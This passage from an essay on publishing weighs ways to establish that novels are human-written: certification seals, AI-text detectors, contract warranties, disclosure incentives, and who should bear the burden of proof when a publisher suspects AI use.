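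Both could be right. Because the scheme is voluntary, it may mostly attract honest authors, and most certified books may well be human-written. But the logo would do little to clear an author suspected of using AI, because anyone willing to lie to a publisher could also lie to the Guild. Friedman also sees no evidence yet that readers in general value the logo, although her copy-editor, who reads a lot of fiction, told her she would value it.

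Commercial seals have similar weaknesses. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes the Authenticity Initiative, which charges authors $50 a year and relies on their pledge not to use AI-generated content. Verify My Writing does check the text with Pangram, and offers a seal to books that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing, so its seal is subject to Pangram's errors. An author can also scan her own book. One writer replying to Michel planned to link to a clean Pangram report in query letters, using a $20 subscription that covers 300,000 words a month. But an author with that subscription could keep rewording AI text until the report came back clean. A scan by the publisher is better evidence because the author can't choose which result the publisher sees.

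### Promises and disclosure

The Guild defends its scheme by pointing out that publishers already rely on authors' promises. They don't check an author's warranty of original work before signing, but rely on her legal liability if it proves false. A clause about AI works the same way. It doesn't detect AI use, but it gives the publisher a claim against the author for its losses if the book later has to be withdrawn.

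That protection is limited, because the publisher still has to show that the author broke her promise, and she may already have spent her advance. Even if the publisher gets its money back, it won't gain copyright in chapters that a model wrote. The clause may also make an author answer for things she can't know. One commenter on Friedman's article asked how an author who had worked on a manuscript for years could be sure that an early editor never used AI. Rasenberger says the Guild's licence makes authors liable for AI text they know about. Under a contract that demanded an absolute guarantee, an author in the position Mia Ballard describes would be in breach even though she didn't know her editor had used AI.

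Some people in the book trade would rather have authors disclose AI use than try to detect it. An opinion piece in The Bookseller argues that detection works now only because AI prose still has recognizable flaws. Its example is autonovel, a free program from the AI lab Nous Research that plans, drafts, revises and typesets a novel without human help. The program's first novel ran to 79,000 words, and it includes modules for removing the habits that give AI prose away. The article cites no test of whether detectors catch the result, and in independent tests newer models have not evaded detectors simply by writing better. Its stronger argument, which McIlroy also makes, is that a punitive atmosphere "rewards concealment" and favours those best able to hide their use of AI.

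An author who used AI can have a financial reason to hide it. Suppose an author with a $50,000 deal had a chatbot polish three chapters. If half of all publishers would drop her for admitting it, she would keep $25,000 on average by disclosing. If she stayed silent and had a one-in-five chance of getting caught and losing the deal, she would keep $40,000 on average. To make disclosure the better choice, publishers would have to forgive more than four out of five authors who disclosed such use, or catch more than half of those who didn't. Harsher penalties for hiding AI use would help too, but they would also fall on authors whose books a detector had wrongly flagged.

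Disclosure doesn't fully replace detection, because if concealment carried no risk, the only authors to disclose would be those who expected no penalty or were honest regardless. Publishers could encourage honesty by stating in advance which uses of AI they accept, so that an author who had used a grammar checker wouldn't have to guess whether admitting it would lose her the contract.

### Who should have to prove it?

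Rasenberger told *WIRED* that it is unreasonable to expect writers to produce extra evidence that they are human, and that the Guild opposes making them use recording software. She had heard of several people who ran their own writing through detectors, which flagged it as AI. It is harder to prove that an author never used AI than that she did, because a single chatbot log can reveal its use but no number of drafts can rule it out.

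Avis (2026) takes the objection further in *Articles of Faith*, arguing that an accusation has "stopped being a question of fact" when it rests entirely on a detector's score and the writer's drafts are disregarded. That goes too far, because whether she used AI is still a question of fact, and a score can be evidence for or against it. But an inquiry is unfair if the publisher asks for drafts when no drafts could change its mind.

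The burden of proof may also fall more heavily on some authors than others. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, argues that when Black writers succeed, people suddenly want proof that a human did the work, while publishers themselves use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters. Any such bias would be hard for an author to challenge, because an editor can ask one novelist for drafts and not another without explaining why.

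Publishers can reply that they have to vouch for what they sell. They offer a novel to booksellers and readers as the author's work and may license it to publishers abroad, so they need to know that they own the rights they are selling. Falade's agents similarly said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them. According to SmarterArticles, his manuscript "failed to be provable" rather than failing a test. Few novels would meet that standard if anyone seriously questioned them.

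It makes sense for the burden of proof to depend on what the publisher wants to do. Before signing a contract, it can turn a book down for any reason, including doubt. If it rejects the book over AI use after signing, it is accusing the author of breaking a promise, so it should have to show that she did. It needs even stronger evidence before naming her in public or writing to other publishers, because that can end her chances of being published anywhere. It should never treat a lack of records as an admission that she used AI.

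If enough authors volunteer timestamped drafts, however, editors may start to wonder whether those who don't have used AI. Providing drafts would then become a requirement in practice, even if no publisher had announced one, and authors who write by hand or throw away old versions would find it hardest to meet.

The novelist Andrea Bartz, a lead plaintiff in the authors' copyright case against Anthropic, has a book due in 2027, *Delete Your Account*, that includes chatbot conversations and marketing copy she wrote to sound like a language model. She told *WIRED* she is worried about what will happen if someone decides that AI wrote them. A detector could easily flag those pages, and a reader who saw only the score would not know that she had imitated AI on purpose. Her publisher can ask her about them before the book comes out and keep a record of her answer.
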